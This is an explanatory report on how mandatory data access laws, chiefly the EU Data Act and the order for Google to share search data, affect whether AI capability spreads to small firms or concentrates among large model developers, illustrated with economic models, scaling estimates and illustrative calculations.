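# Mandatory Data Access Laws and Who Gains AI Capability From Them

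## What data access laws require and what it means for AI capability to concentrate

A data access law is a statute, regulation or court order that requires a company to share data it holds. The recipients may be the customers whose activity produced the data, companies those customers choose, competitors or researchers. European laws cover data from bank accounts, connected machines, web searches and medical records. In the United States, a federal court has ordered Google to share part of its search data with competitors. Lawmakers wrote the older rules mainly to help customers switch suppliers. Data access laws now affect artificial intelligence too, because developers use data to build AI systems and the systems use more data when they answer questions. A law that moves data from one firm to another may therefore move some of the ability to build and run AI.

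### A farmer's request

A modern tractor can record engine hours, fuel consumption and hydraulic pressure (examples given by the law firm Härting) and send the readings to its manufacturer. A farmer in the European Union who owns one may want an independent app to combine those readings with records from the sprayer, the seed supplier and the farm's accounts. This is a common wish. Morrison (2026), in *The first job AI found on farm?*, reported that the large British farms in a group called Catalyst Farming use AI mainly to extract, standardise and collate information from separate systems, and much less to make decisions. British farms are outside EU law, but a Danish farmer with machines from three makers has the same problem.

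The Danish farmer has a legal right to the readings under the European Union's *Data Act* (2023), which has applied since 12 September 2025. The farmer, or the app company acting on the farmer's behalf, sends the manufacturer a request. The manufacturer may check that the farmer is the tractor's user, but may ask only for the information it needs to do so. It then agrees terms with the app company. If some of the data would reveal trade secrets, the two companies agree on how to keep it confidential. If they can't agree, the manufacturer may withhold that data, but it must give written reasons and notify the national authority. The manufacturer must send the app company everything else without undue delay, in a machine-readable format, at the same quality it has itself, and in real time where feasible. The app company uses the data for the purpose the farmer agreed to and, as a rule, erases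 it when it is no longer needed for that purpose.

### Six features of a data access law

Six features describe this request and any data access law: who must share data, whose request triggers the duty to share, which data the duty covers, who may receive the data, at what price, and for what uses.

The data holder is the company that must share the data, here the manufacturer. *Data Act explained*, an official European Commission guide, gives the similar example of a bulldozer, where the manufacturer would typically be the data holder and the company operating the bulldozer is the user. Most micro and small manufacturers are exempt. Only the user can trigger the duty to share, so an app company cannot demand someone else's tractor data on its own. The manufacturer may not give the data to a recipient unless the user has asked.

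The duty covers raw readings and readings that the manufacturer has processed only enough to make them usable, such as a speed, a temperature or a flow rate. It excludes anything the manufacturer has inferred from them with its own complex algorithms. This matters for AI because the app company must still build or rent the model that turns sensor readings into advice. *Data Act* (Car, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports experts' complaint that the boundary between "pre-processed" data, which is in scope, and "processed" data, which is not, is unclear.

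The farmer may choose almost any business to receive the data. The main exception is a gatekeeper, a very large platform company that the Commission has designated under the EU's Digital Markets Act. A gatekeeper may not obtain the data from the manufacturer, from the farmer who requested it or from the app company, and it may not pay the farmer to ask for it. The manufacturer also does not have to share data with recipients based outside the EU, according to the Commission's guide.

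The farmer pays nothing for the data. The app company may have to pay, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. If formatting, storing and sending the data costs the manufacturer €1,000 a year, a small or medium-sized app company with no larger affiliate owes at most that amount, and so does a non-profit research organisation. A bigger recipient may owe more, because the manufacturer can also take into account what it invested in collecting the data, and add a margin.

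Purpose limits restrict how the data may be used. The app company may use the data only as it agreed with the farmer. It may not use the data to develop a competing tractor, but it may compete with the manufacturer's advice service. The Data Act does not list AI training among its forbidden uses, so whether the app company may train a model on the readings depends mostly on its agreement with the farmer, and on data protection law where the readings reveal something about a person.

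### Three designs

The tractor rule gives access at the user's request. Open banking works the same way, as when a bank's customer lets a budgeting app read their account. Under both, data moves one customer at a time, so a company that wants the field records of ten thousand farms has to persuade ten thousand farmers to share them.

Other laws give rivals access in bulk. A July 2026 decision, explained in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, requires Google to supply competing search engines, including AI chatbots that search the web, with data on what people typed, saw and clicked. Individual searchers don't request the transfer, so Google must first anonymise the data and recipients must pass an audit. Recipients pay Google's added costs plus a limited return on capital. They may use the data only to improve search, and may not use it to train general-purpose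 AI models, which are trained on broad data and can be used for many different tasks. A single successful application gives the recipient data about a very large number of people, so a regulator has more reason to restrict what the recipient does with it.

The European Health Data Space sets up a permit system for health research. Once its research rules take effect, a university or company will apply to a public body, which will examine the purpose and, if it approves, let the applicant analyse patients' records in a secure computing environment. An official will decide whether to grant access, whereas under the tractor rule the customer decides.

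Companies also get data that no law requires the holder to share. Under a voluntary licence, the holder decides whether to grant access, to whom and on what terms. Web scraping copies what a website shows to any visitor, often without the owner's agreement, but cannot reach readings stored on a manufacturer's private servers. Open data is data that its holder publishes for anyone to reuse.

If firms can license data voluntarily, a law that compels them to share it needs a justification. European Union lawmakers gave several in the Data Act's preamble, including that data holders have too little incentive to share, that contracts and technical interfaces cost money, and that stronger parties abuse their bargaining position. A theoretical paper, *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026), proves that competing firms always have some data-sharing arrangement,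 possibly partial and lopsided, from which all of them gain. In its experiments on real-world data, however, the gains were substantial mainly where the firms started with similar amounts of data, and the paper leaves open whether unequal firms could do as well. A voluntary deal looks least likely between very unequal firms, such as a dominant manufacturer and a start-up, and data access laws address that kind of gap.

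### What an AI system needs besides data

An AI system has five inputs: data, compute, algorithms, skilled people and distribution. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Algorithms are the methods by which a model learns and produces output. Skilled people design and repair all of this. Distribution is the route to users, such as being the default assistant on a phone.

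A few companies control some of these inputs. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, put Nvidia's share of the market for GPUs, the chips most developers use for AI, at 90 per cent in 2023. Three cloud providers had 74 per cent of the cloud market that year. A data access law changes neither share, but it acts on another risk in the brief, the feedback loop in which a product's users generate data that improves the product and so attracts more users. According to the European Commission, Google Search's market share of more than 90 per cent gives Google user data that no competitor can match, and Google uses the data to improve its search algorithm. How much a rival's AI would improve with such data is a separate, empirical question.

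It also depends on how the rival uses the data. In training, a developer runs a model over a large collection of examples and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that its predictions get better. These adjustments stay in the model and shape the answers that every later user receives, and the developer has no simple way to remove one farmer's records afterward. Training can also be done on a smaller scale. The app company could train a narrow model to predict fuel use from a few thousand tractors, or it could fine-tune a finished general-purpose model, which means training it a little further on farm examples.

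Grounding does not change the model's parameters. When the farmer asks a question, software finds the relevant records and passes them to the model with the question, and the model uses them to answer. If the farmer later withdraws access, the model's next answer can no longer draw on fresh records. Chatbots ground their answers in web pages the same way. This requires a good search system, so Google's search data can help them even under a ban on using it to train general-purpose models.

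The American tractor maker John Deere uses grounding in JD, an assistant it began offering to selected US farms in September 2026. *Deere launches Into AI Race With 'JD'* (Reichenberger, 2026) reported that JD answers from the farm's own records. Deere promises not to train JD or any other AI system on those records. The assistant runs on a large language model whose supplier Deere declined to name. With tractor data obtained through a farmer's request and a rented model, an independent app company could offer a rival to JD without training anything. The Next Web's *John Deere launches JD, an AI assistant that answers questions* named PerPlant, a Copenhagen start-up, as the sort of company that needs the data.

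### Concentration on three levels

AI capability is what a firm's AI systems can do, either across many tasks or in one field such as crop advice. It concentrates when a few actors gather it and diffuses when it spreads to many. Whether a change concentrates or diffuses capability depends on which actors one compares.

One way to judge concentration is to compare firms in a single sector, such as companies that sell advice to farmers. AI can increase or reduce concentration within a sector. An OECD (2025) paper on markets that use AI found that AI's effect on competition depends heavily on context, including firms' size and access to inputs. *AI and the Economy* (2026) likewise allows for rising concentration in some sectors and a surge of new firms in others.

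AI capability has recently been spreading to more developers of general-purpose models. The OECD counted 9 developers offering language models for cognitive tasks in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number with a model at the price-performance frontier, where no competitor offers better quality for the same price, rose from 2 to 8 in about three years, and few stayed there for more than several months. The OECD brief still calls the market highly oligopolistic, and nearly all the leading models come from the United States or China.

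The remaining comparison is between the large model developers and everyone else, and it concerns how much the others depend on them. Even with eight strong developers instead of two, the firms that build on their models may be unable to do without them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international panel of experts, described a growing reliance on large technology companies for chips, cloud storage and access to models. It forecast that a few companies would probably dominate decisions about how general-purpose AI is developed and deployed. Concentration therefore affects safety, because the same few companies would decide how much testing is enough and whom to refuse.

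AI capability can spread within a sector while concentrating among the developers that supply its models. Suppose the Data Act brings ten new farm apps to market and farmers switch to them from the manufacturers' own services. Capability has then spread within the farm sector. But if all ten apps run on models from the same two developers, those developers gain revenue, and every adviser in the sector depends on their prices and rules. If the contracts also let one developer train on the farm records its model processes, that developer pulls ahead of the other and may eventually advise farmers directly.

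### Two expectations

Data access laws could spread AI capability to smaller firms or mainly help the large model developers. The case for the first outcome is that a small firm can now rent most of what it lacks, including computing power and models. The price of models of a given quality fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026 on the OECD's index. But a start-up cannot rent a competitor's private records, so a law that opens them removes an obstacle that money alone would not. European officials reason in this way. The European Commission expects the new flows of machine data to be particularly valuable to smaller companies, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026) that she hoped for alternatives to both Google Search and Google's AI services.

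The opposite expectation is that data is worth most to whoever already has the other inputs. A company with thousands of engineers and its own data centres will probably get more out of the same records than a start-up will. Compliance costs also favour larger companies. The University of Luxembourg's *The EU Data Act is Now Applying* (2026) raises the question of whether rules on technical protection will favour large incumbents, which can afford sophisticated encryption and access controls. Barring gatekeepers from receiving data only partly offsets these advantages, because a large model developer that the Commission has not designated as a gatekeeper can qualify as a recipient much as a start-up does.

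These expectations differ on who will request the data. If the laws spread AI capability, small and new firms should make most of the requests and end up with products that take customers from the data holders. If the laws mainly serve the large developers, the heaviest users should be companies with a lot of compute, or small firms whose products consist largely of another company's model.

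## How much shared data adds to what an AI developer can do

Whether a data access law helps a start-up more than a large model developer depends partly on how much each improves from the same records. The improvement is large for some kinds of data and slight for others, and it also depends on the firm's other resources.

### One data set, many firms

Data is non-rival, meaning that one firm's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Ten app companies can analyse one tractor's fuel readings at the same time. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, built a model of a whole economy on this property. One of their examples is software that helps doctors diagnose skin cancer. If each hospital trains its own software on its own patients' images, every developer works from a small sample. Competing developers could instead all train on every patient's images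 without reducing the data available to the others.

Firms that own data may withhold it because selling it helps rivals that could replace them. Jones and Tonetti (2019, working-paper version) quantify this. In their baseline case, a firm that sells all its data faces a 20 per cent yearly rate of displacement, or an expected life of five years. Given that risk, firms let others use only 13 per cent of their data. A planner acting for society would choose 56 per cent, and consumers who owned the data would sell 49 per cent. Consumption per person is about 9 per cent lower when firms own the data than when consumers do.

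The tractor owner's right under the EU Data Act resembles consumer ownership in that a farmer can send the same readings to several recipients, and the manufacturer can't refuse merely because it fears a rival. However, any compensation under the Act goes to the manufacturer, while the consumers in the model earn money from each sale.

Jones and Tonetti caution that their figures illustrate the forces in the model and do not measure the US economy. The model also assumes that all firms benefit equally from data, so it is useful for studying how much an economy gains from sharing data, but much less useful for studying how that gain is split between a start-up and a company with a hundred times its computing power.

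### Diminishing returns

Researchers who study how a model improves with more training examples often fit a curve of this form:

E(n) = E₀ + a·n^(−b)

E(n) is the model's error rate after training on n examples. E₀ is the error that would remain however many examples of this kind the developer added. The symbol a stands for the removable error when n is 1, and b sets how fast the removable error shrinks as n grows.

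Suppose an app company predicts tractors' fuel use, and that E₀ is 5 per cent, a is 20 and b is 0.5 (all invented). Its error is 7 per cent with records from 100 tractors, 5.2 per cent with 10,000 and 5.02 per cent with a million, so the last 990,000 tractors reduce the error by only 0.18 percentage points. If b is 0.1 instead, the error is 17.6 per cent with 100 tractors, 13 per cent with 10,000 and 10 per cent with a million. The error approaches 5 per cent more slowly in this case, but the last 990,000 tractors still reduce it by about 3 percentage points.

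Measured values of b tend to be low. Jones and Tonetti took results from experiments at Google and Facebook, where researchers had trained image-recognition systems on ever larger collections, up to 300 million images at Google. Five estimates of b ran from 0.033 to 0.143, with a mean of 0.082. These fits set the floor at zero, and Google's results gave no hint of flattening at the top end. Jones and Tonetti also cite work by Hestness and colleagues, who found values between 0.07 and 0.35 across speech recognition, translation and image classification. The difference between those values matters a great deal in practice:

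| Value of b | Fall in removable error when data doubles | Data needed to halve removable error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 5% | about 20,000 times as much |
| 0.082 | 5–6% | about 4,700 times as much |
| 0.35 | 22% | about 7 times as much |
| 0.5 | 29% | 4 times as much |

A rival with a hundredth of the data holder's examples would have about 1.5 times the data holder's removable error if b were 0.082, and five times if b were 0.35. A law that closed the data gap would help the rival in both cases, but much more in the second.

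More recent work also finds diminishing returns, at varying rates. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates how the performance of computer-vision systems responds to data, compute and the number of parameters. In most configurations it covers, raising all three inputs by 1 per cent raises performance by less than 1 per cent. Returns diminish more gradually on harder tasks. The one exception was a system that sorted images into a thousand classes with few resources. Its performance rose more than in proportion to the inputs until they reached a medium scale. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) finds, using simulated and real data, that the gap between a model's performance and the best achievable performance closes slowly as the sample grows.

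The benefit of more data also depends on what kind of data is added. In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019) used Amazon's retail sales data to study what made its sales forecasts more accurate. A longer sales history improved the forecasts, but adding more products had essentially no effect, although in theory both should help, with diminishing returns to each. According to Jones and Tonetti, an earlier version of the study found that forecasts for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data. Four weeks of data would then help twice as much as one week, and doubling the benefit again would take sixteen weeks.

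If farm data behaves like Amazon's, five more years of one farm's records would improve that farm's forecasts more than a season's records from fifty other farms. The Data Act would suit that pattern because it releases data one farmer at a time. But the comparison with Amazon is only an analogy. Where the valuable events are rare, such as an unusual engine failure, a single farm may never record one, and a recipient needs data from many machines to have enough examples. Jones and Tonetti mention a related study of experiments on an internet search engine, in which Azevedo and colleagues suggested that a few rare outcomes may have very high returns.

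### From users to data and back

The strength of the feedback loop between users, data and quality depends on how much quality improves with data and how much business the firm gains from better quality.

Jones and Tonetti model a simple data feedback loop. A firm's output equals its workforce multiplied by its data raised to a power η (eta), and every sale produces new data. If the firm hires 10 per cent more workers, it sells more, collects more data, becomes slightly more productive and sells a little more again. In total, output grows in proportion to the workforce raised to the power 1/(1 − η). Their preferred value for η is 0.06, based on a rough guess that data accounts for about 5 per cent of the economy. At that value, hiring 10 per cent more workers raises output by 10.7 per cent. With η at 0.3, it raises output by 14.6 per cent. In both cases each round adds less than the one before,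 so the growth levels off.

The calculation changes if customers readily switch to whichever product is slightly better. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in quality brings in s per cent more users. The loop then reinforces itself when η × s is greater than 1, and one firm's lead grows until there are no more customers to win. With η at 0.06, s would have to exceed about 17, but with η at 0.3 it would only have to exceed about 3.3. Small returns to data therefore don't rule out a runaway lead in a market where people all choose the same best product, as they might with a free search engine. For search, the evidence on how much data improves quality is mixed, and Jones and Tonetti cite a study by Chiou and Tucker that found keeping search logs longer had little effect on accuracy.

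A data access law weakens the feedback loop because rivals also receive the data that a firm's users produce. It does not affect any advantage the firm gets from its engineers, computing power or place as the default on a phone.

### An invented example

A small calculation shows how the gains may divide. The numbers are invented. Let the quality of a firm's AI product in one field, such as crop advice, be

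Quality = D^0.3 × C^0.3

where D is the firm's data about that field and C is everything else it has, including compute, algorithms and skilled people. The exponents of 0.3 build in diminishing returns, since doubling the data raises quality by only about 23 per cent. A data holder, such as a tractor manufacturer, has D = 100 and C = 10. A small entrant has D = 1 and C = 1. A large model developer has little field data but enormous resources, so D = 1 and C = 100. Their qualities are about 7.9, 1 and 4.

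Now a law gives everyone the manufacturer's data, so D is 100 for all three. The manufacturer's quality stays at 7.9, the entrant's rises to 4 and the large developer's rises to 15.8. The entrant has gone from an eighth of the manufacturer's quality to half, and the large developer has gone from half to twice. The entrant still has a quarter of the large developer's quality, because the data multiplied both their scores by four, but the gap between them has widened from 3 points to almost 12.

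If the law shuts out the large developer, as the Data Act does with gatekeepers, the manufacturer scores 7.9 and the large developer and the entrant score 4 each. The entrant has caught up with the large developer, which has a hundred times its resources. But the best product farmers can buy scores 7.9 instead of 15.8.

The entrant could also rent computing power and a model. If these raise its C to 10, the shared data brings its quality to 7.9, the same as the manufacturer's. Renting the large developer's best model might raise the entrant's C close to 100 and its quality close to 15.8. But the entrant would then depend on that developer's price and terms, and a rule that barred the developer from receiving the data would have to cover this arrangement too.

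Changing the exponents changes who was initially ahead and how much the data is worth. Each table cell gives the qualities of the data holder, the entrant and the large developer, in that order.

| Exponent on data, on other inputs | Before sharing | Everyone receives the data | Large developer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3 | 7.9, 1, 4 | 7.9, 4, 15.8 | 7.9, 4, 4 |
| 0.3, 0.1 | 5, 1, 1.6 | 5, 4, 6.3 | 5, 4, 1.6 |
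| 0.1, 0.3 | 3.2, 1, 4 | 3.2, 1.6, 6.3 | 3.2, 1.6, 4 |
| 0.06, 0.3 | 2.6, 1, 4 | 2.6, 1.3, 5.2 | 2.6, 1.3, 4 |

In the second row, where data matters a lot and other inputs matter little, sharing nearly closes the gap between the entrant and the manufacturer, and excluding the large developer puts the entrant well ahead of it. In the third and fourth rows, the large developer already beats the manufacturer without any of the manufacturer's data. Sharing raises the entrant's quality by 60 per cent or less, and the large developer stays in front even when it is excluded. The exponent in the last row is Jones and Tonetti's value for data's role in the whole economy, which may be too low for a field that depends heavily on data.

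In every row, sharing leaves the entrant's ratio to the large developer unchanged. This follows from assumptions in the formula, each of which is open to dispute.

One assumption is that the two firms start with equal data. If the large developer already had D = 10, from licences or from farm websites, its quality before sharing would be 7.9, and the law would double its quality and quadruple the entrant's. The entrant's quality would rise from an eighth of the developer's to a quarter.

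Another assumption is that data and other inputs multiply each other, so a firm with more engineers and chips gains more from every record. If they add instead, with quality equal to D^0.3 + C^0.3, the scores change from 6, 2 and 5 to 6, 5 and 8. The large developer still ends up ahead, but the entrant's quality rises from 40 to 63 per cent of the large developer's.

The formula also sets no upper limit on quality, whereas the error curve implies that a fuel forecast can only get so good. If 8 were the highest quality possible in this field, the large developer would stop there after sharing, almost level with the manufacturer at 7.9. Small firms therefore have better prospects in a narrow task with a low limit than in an open-ended one. The formula leaves out the fixed cost of receiving the data, which is the greatest burden for the smallest firm.

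*The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) notes that economists have yet to settle how data enters a firm's production function, including whether compute and labour can substitute for it. The ideal evidence would be a record of which data sets each AI firm uses, how its models perform and what it earns, but no such record is public.

### What limits the strongest general models

In the example, the large developer lacks field data. It might also want that data for its general-purpose models, depending on what those models lack.

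Developers train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. In reinforcement learning, the developer sets the model tasks, scores its attempts and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

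Pretraining uses mainly web text, and improvements in that text have mattered a lot. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took the best publicly known training recipe and a new public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models with different pairings of recipe and collection. They then measured how much each improvement reduced the computation needed to reach the same score on a set of fairly easy tests. Better data reduced it 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collections draw on scrapes of the whole internet, and their compilers filter them with software trained to predict which pages will improve a model.

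The gains from data and from model design were also mostly independent of each other, and adding them explained 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. This doesn't show that the inputs in the example add up rather than multiply, because inputs that multiply on one scale of quality add up on a logarithmic scale, and nobody has established which scale test scores follow.

Patel and Han doubt that their result carries over to the largest models. Their biggest runs used 10^19 arithmetic operations, about a ten-millionth of what a leading model may use. A small model can store little, so its developer has to choose text carefully, while a large one can learn what is useful from a mass of mediocre text. Quantity may matter more for large models, and the internet has a limited supply of text. Patel and Han suggest that pretraining progress would stall if synthetic data, which models generate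 for training other models, could not extend that supply. They did not test whether it can, and they say they have no active reason to expect a stall.

So far there is no sign that gains from pretraining are running out. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, analysed figures OpenAI published on how well 13 of its models predicted a fixed set of text from the company's own code. It found that the models' prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The figures don't show whether more data, better algorithms or more computation caused the change, and a test on code can't establish whether the same is true for other kinds of text.

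Other evidence also points to the second stage of training, after pretraining, as a source of capability gains. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported figures from Kaplan's post showing that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 on the index to o3's 149. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a near-doubling in the pace of progress to April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning.

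If much of the improvement in models now comes from reinforcement learning, developers may run short of good tasks before they run short of text. A useful task needs a reliable way to score an answer, and in specialised fields experts have to write the task, the scoring rule or both. Users' conversations can show a developer which requests its model handles badly, and a company with many users sees more of these requests. Licensed archives of news or scientific papers contain better text on average than the web, but much less of it. Because developers don't disclose their training sets, any ranking of these sources is partly guesswork.

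Raw sector data is poorly suited to the stage of training that uses text. A general model would learn little from a year of hydraulic pressure readings except about hydraulics. Records that include outcomes are more promising. Harvest results could be used to score a model's planting advice, and repayment histories could be used to score its judgements about credit. A large model developer might therefore want some of the data released under access laws as a source of training tasks. If so, a ban on using that data to train general-purpose models would deprive the developer of something useful.

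Algorithms matter at least as much. Kaplan wrote in his post that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and he credited algorithmic progress. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion thread about the post, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. One reply points out that the largest Claude models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In the example's terms, a large model developer's C includes methods that its own researchers worked out. A data access law doesn't transfer these methods, and a small firm can use them only by renting the finished model.

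### Sector data against general models

If private sector data were decisive, a company with a large archive should be able to beat general-purpose models in its own field. Bloomberg, the financial data company, tried this. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes how the company trained a language model with 50 billion parameters on general text and financial documents that its analysts had collected and curated over forty years. The model did far better than existing models on financial tasks and at least as well on general ones.

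Its lead did not last the year. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's general-purpose models on eight public financial data sets and compared the results with Bloomberg's published scores. They also included small models that other researchers had trained for one task each. The scores below run from 0 to 100. Question-answering scores are the percentage answered correctly, and the rest are F1 scores, which penalise both missed items and false alarms.

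| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment in financial news and posts | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Sorting headlines about commodities | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Identifying relations in company filings | no score | 46.9 | 56.3 |
| Answering a chain of questions about financial figures | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

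GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on three of the four tasks where both had scores, with a wide margin on question answering. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's larger size may explain this. The sector data in Bloomberg's archive still gave BloombergGPT an advantage over earlier models. Compared with three general models that were already available when Bloomberg built it, BloombergGPT scored highest on sentiment, headlines and question answering, and practically matched the best of them on names. A much stronger general model then eliminated that advantage, much as a large C can outweigh a large D in the example.

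The comparison doesn't fully test the value of Bloomberg's archive, because its tasks were public benchmarks. BloombergGPT's developers had also built internal benchmarks that reflect the company's own work more closely, and the archive may have helped more on those.

The results in the right-hand column are more encouraging for small firms. Models far smaller than GPT-4 beat it at sorting headlines, finding names and identifying relations, because their developers had trained them on labelled examples of the specific task. At finding names, a simple statistical model scored 82.7 after training on documents similar to the test set, but only 17.2 after training on material from outside finance. With the right few thousand examples, a firm without a data centre could build a model that outperformed the best general model of the day on a narrow task.

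GPT-4 is now several generations old, and its wins and losses may not hold for the models of 2026. Company practice has also changed. Deere has more farm machinery data than almost anyone, yet its assistant JD relies on another company's language model and on grounding, which means giving the model relevant data when it answers. That commercial choice doesn't show which approach works better. But however much text a general model was trained on, it can't know what a particular farmer sprayed last Tuesday unless it is given that data. Such data stays useful as models improve, and a small firm that obtains it can use it with whichever model is best at the time.

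For training narrow models, the labels matter as much as the records. The skin-cancer software in Jones and Tonetti's example uses images that come with pathology reports and outcomes. A manufacturer's diagnosis of a failing pump may count as inferred data, which the Data Act excludes. An app company that receives ten thousand temperature curves still has to find out from repair invoices or farmers which pumps broke.

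## The EU Data Act: data from connected products

An app company must obtain temperature curves before it can match them with repair invoices. In the European Union, its legal route to them is the Data Act (Regulation (EU) 2023/2854). The Act applies to connected products, which collect data about their performance, use or surroundings and can transmit it. Cars, ships, medical devices, household appliances and factory machines can all qualify. The Act consists of binding articles and a preamble of numbered recitals. The recitals impose no duties, but they help courts interpret the articles and contain the clearest guidance on several points that matter for AI.

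### Which data the right covers

A factory that owns a connected air compressor has a right, as its user, to "readily available" data, meaning data that the manufacturer obtains or could lawfully obtain without disproportionate effort. If a vibration sensor's readings never leave a control chip in the motor housing, the factory has no right to them, and the manufacturer does not have to add storage or a transmitter. Under Recital 14, the data a product can supply depends mostly on the manufacturer's design choices, so an AI developer relying on the Act can obtain only what a manufacturer decided to bring out of the machine.

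Within that limit, the right is broad. It covers fault messages, hardware status, readings taken while the compressor is idle, and metadata such as the time of each reading. But the manufacturer does not have to invest heavily in cleaning the data, so a recipient may have to do much of that work.

Manufacturers must design connected products that come onto the market after 12 September 2026 so that users can get the data easily, securely and free of charge, in a structured, machine-readable format. Users might plug into the machine or log in to an online account. This duty took effect a year after the right to request data. If factories replace their compressors every fifteen years, about a third of the machines in use will have the new design by 2031. Owners of older machines can still request data, but the manufacturer controls how they receive it.

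### From request to transfer

Anyone who owns, rents or leases the compressor is a user, so one machine can have several users, each with a right to the data they generate. Before the customer signs, the seller must explain what data the machine can produce, in what format, roughly how much, and how to retrieve it. Recital 21 calls for a simple request mechanism that releases the data automatically, without review by the manufacturer.

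The manufacturer and the recipient normally sign a contract, but the user's right doesn't depend on it. If they can't agree, they can turn to a dispute settlement body, and national courts can enforce the right.

The manufacturer, too, may use non-personal data from the compressor only under a contract with the user. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, a law firm's analysis, lists this among the requirements that may burden European manufacturers, since using the data without such a licence is illegal. The burden may be light in practice, because the manufacturer can write the licence into the contract of sale. The agreed purposes can include developing new products, which could allow the manufacturer to train an AI model on data from every machine it sells. A factory that buys one compressor has little leverage to get the clause removed.

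The Act bars the manufacturer from using the data to work out a factory's finances or production methods in a way that damages the factory's market position, and the recipient has similar protection.

### Price and small firms

According to recital 46, the price a recipient pays is not a payment for the data itself. Smaller recipients, whose price is capped at cost, pay only the costs attributable to their own request. The manufacturer has to maintain the technical interface permanently, so it should not charge a start-up for building it. The margin in a large recipient's price can be lower because the user helped to produce the data. The manufacturer must show how it calculated the price, and it bears the burden of proving that its terms don't discriminate between comparable recipients.

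The Data Act exempts many small firms from its main duties, which limits the disproportionate burden that critics of data access rules often cite. A manufacturer with fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million generally doesn't have to design products for data access or share data. Companies that have just grown to medium size are exempt for a transitional year, as are new products from medium-sized companies. The exemption doesn't cover a small firm that belongs to a larger group or builds the product as another company's subcontractor.

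The exemption can also hurt small recipients. Customers of an exempt manufacturer have no right under the Act to their machines' data, so a start-up that wants to serve them depends on the manufacturer's willingness to share it. The complaint about burdens is stronger for medium-sized manufacturers. After its transitional year, a machine builder with 120 employees has much the same duties as a multinational but far fewer lawyers and software engineers.

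### What a recipient may build

A recipient may use the data to create new products and services, "but not to develop a competing connected product" (recital 39). Article 6(2) sets out this ban, and Article 4(10) imposes a similar one on users. Two products compete if their characteristics, price and intended use place them in the same market. The Act does not ban using the data for competing services, because such a ban would discourage innovation (recital 32), so a start-up may train a maintenance model on it. A start-up that trains a model to control the compressor's motor could probably sell it to owners of the machines that supplied the data, but selling it to a rival manufacturer for its next compressor would risk breaking the ban on competing products.

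Recital 15 excludes "information inferred or derived from such data" that results from additional investment. The manufacturer's warning that a bearing will probably fail within a month is therefore out of scope, unless the manufacturer and the factory agree otherwise. A rival that had such warnings could use them as labels to train a model to imitate the manufacturer's diagnoses.

The Maltese lawyer Gauci points out in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI* that the Act also doesn't provide access to training data, a model's weights (its parameters) or model outputs as such. A start-up can't use the Act to obtain a manufacturer's diagnostic system or a large developer's language model.

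AI companies may still have duties under the Act. Gauci notes that if drivers talk to their car through a language model, the model's provider may become a data holder for those exchanges. Recital 23 limits this to exchanges that concern the car. Gauci also argues that a model rented to businesses through a metered interface is hard to distinguish from a cloud service. The Act requires cloud providers to let customers switch to a competitor, and its ban on switching charges takes full effect on 12 January 2027. If Gauci is right, a start-up that builds on a rented model should find it somewhat easier to change supplier, although it would still have to adapt its product to the new model.

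Under the Act, whether a recipient may train AI on the data depends mostly on its agreement with the user. The user may share non-personal data for any lawful purpose and may let the recipient keep it after the original service ends. A factory could therefore allow a developer to train a general-purpose model on its compressor readings. If the readings reveal which employee was on shift, the factory also needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The manufacturer can deal with this by anonymising the data before sending it.

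### Gatekeepers and other large developers

Article 5(3) excludes gatekeepers from receiving data. According to recital 40, they already have an unrivalled ability to acquire data, and including them would probably reduce the benefits for smaller firms. In 2023 the European Commission designated Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as gatekeepers.

OpenAI or Anthropic could ask compressor owners for their readings through an EU subsidiary, as long as the Commission has not designated it as a gatekeeper. Each owner would have to agree, and under recital 38 the developer should receive only what it needs for the service the owner requested. A developer that wanted the readings mainly for training would need owners to agree to that purpose, perhaps by paying them, which the Act forbids only gatekeepers to do.

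Recital 40 bars a recipient from subcontracting its service to a gatekeeper but lets it use a gatekeeper's data processing services. A maintenance start-up may therefore store and analyse compressor data in Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud.

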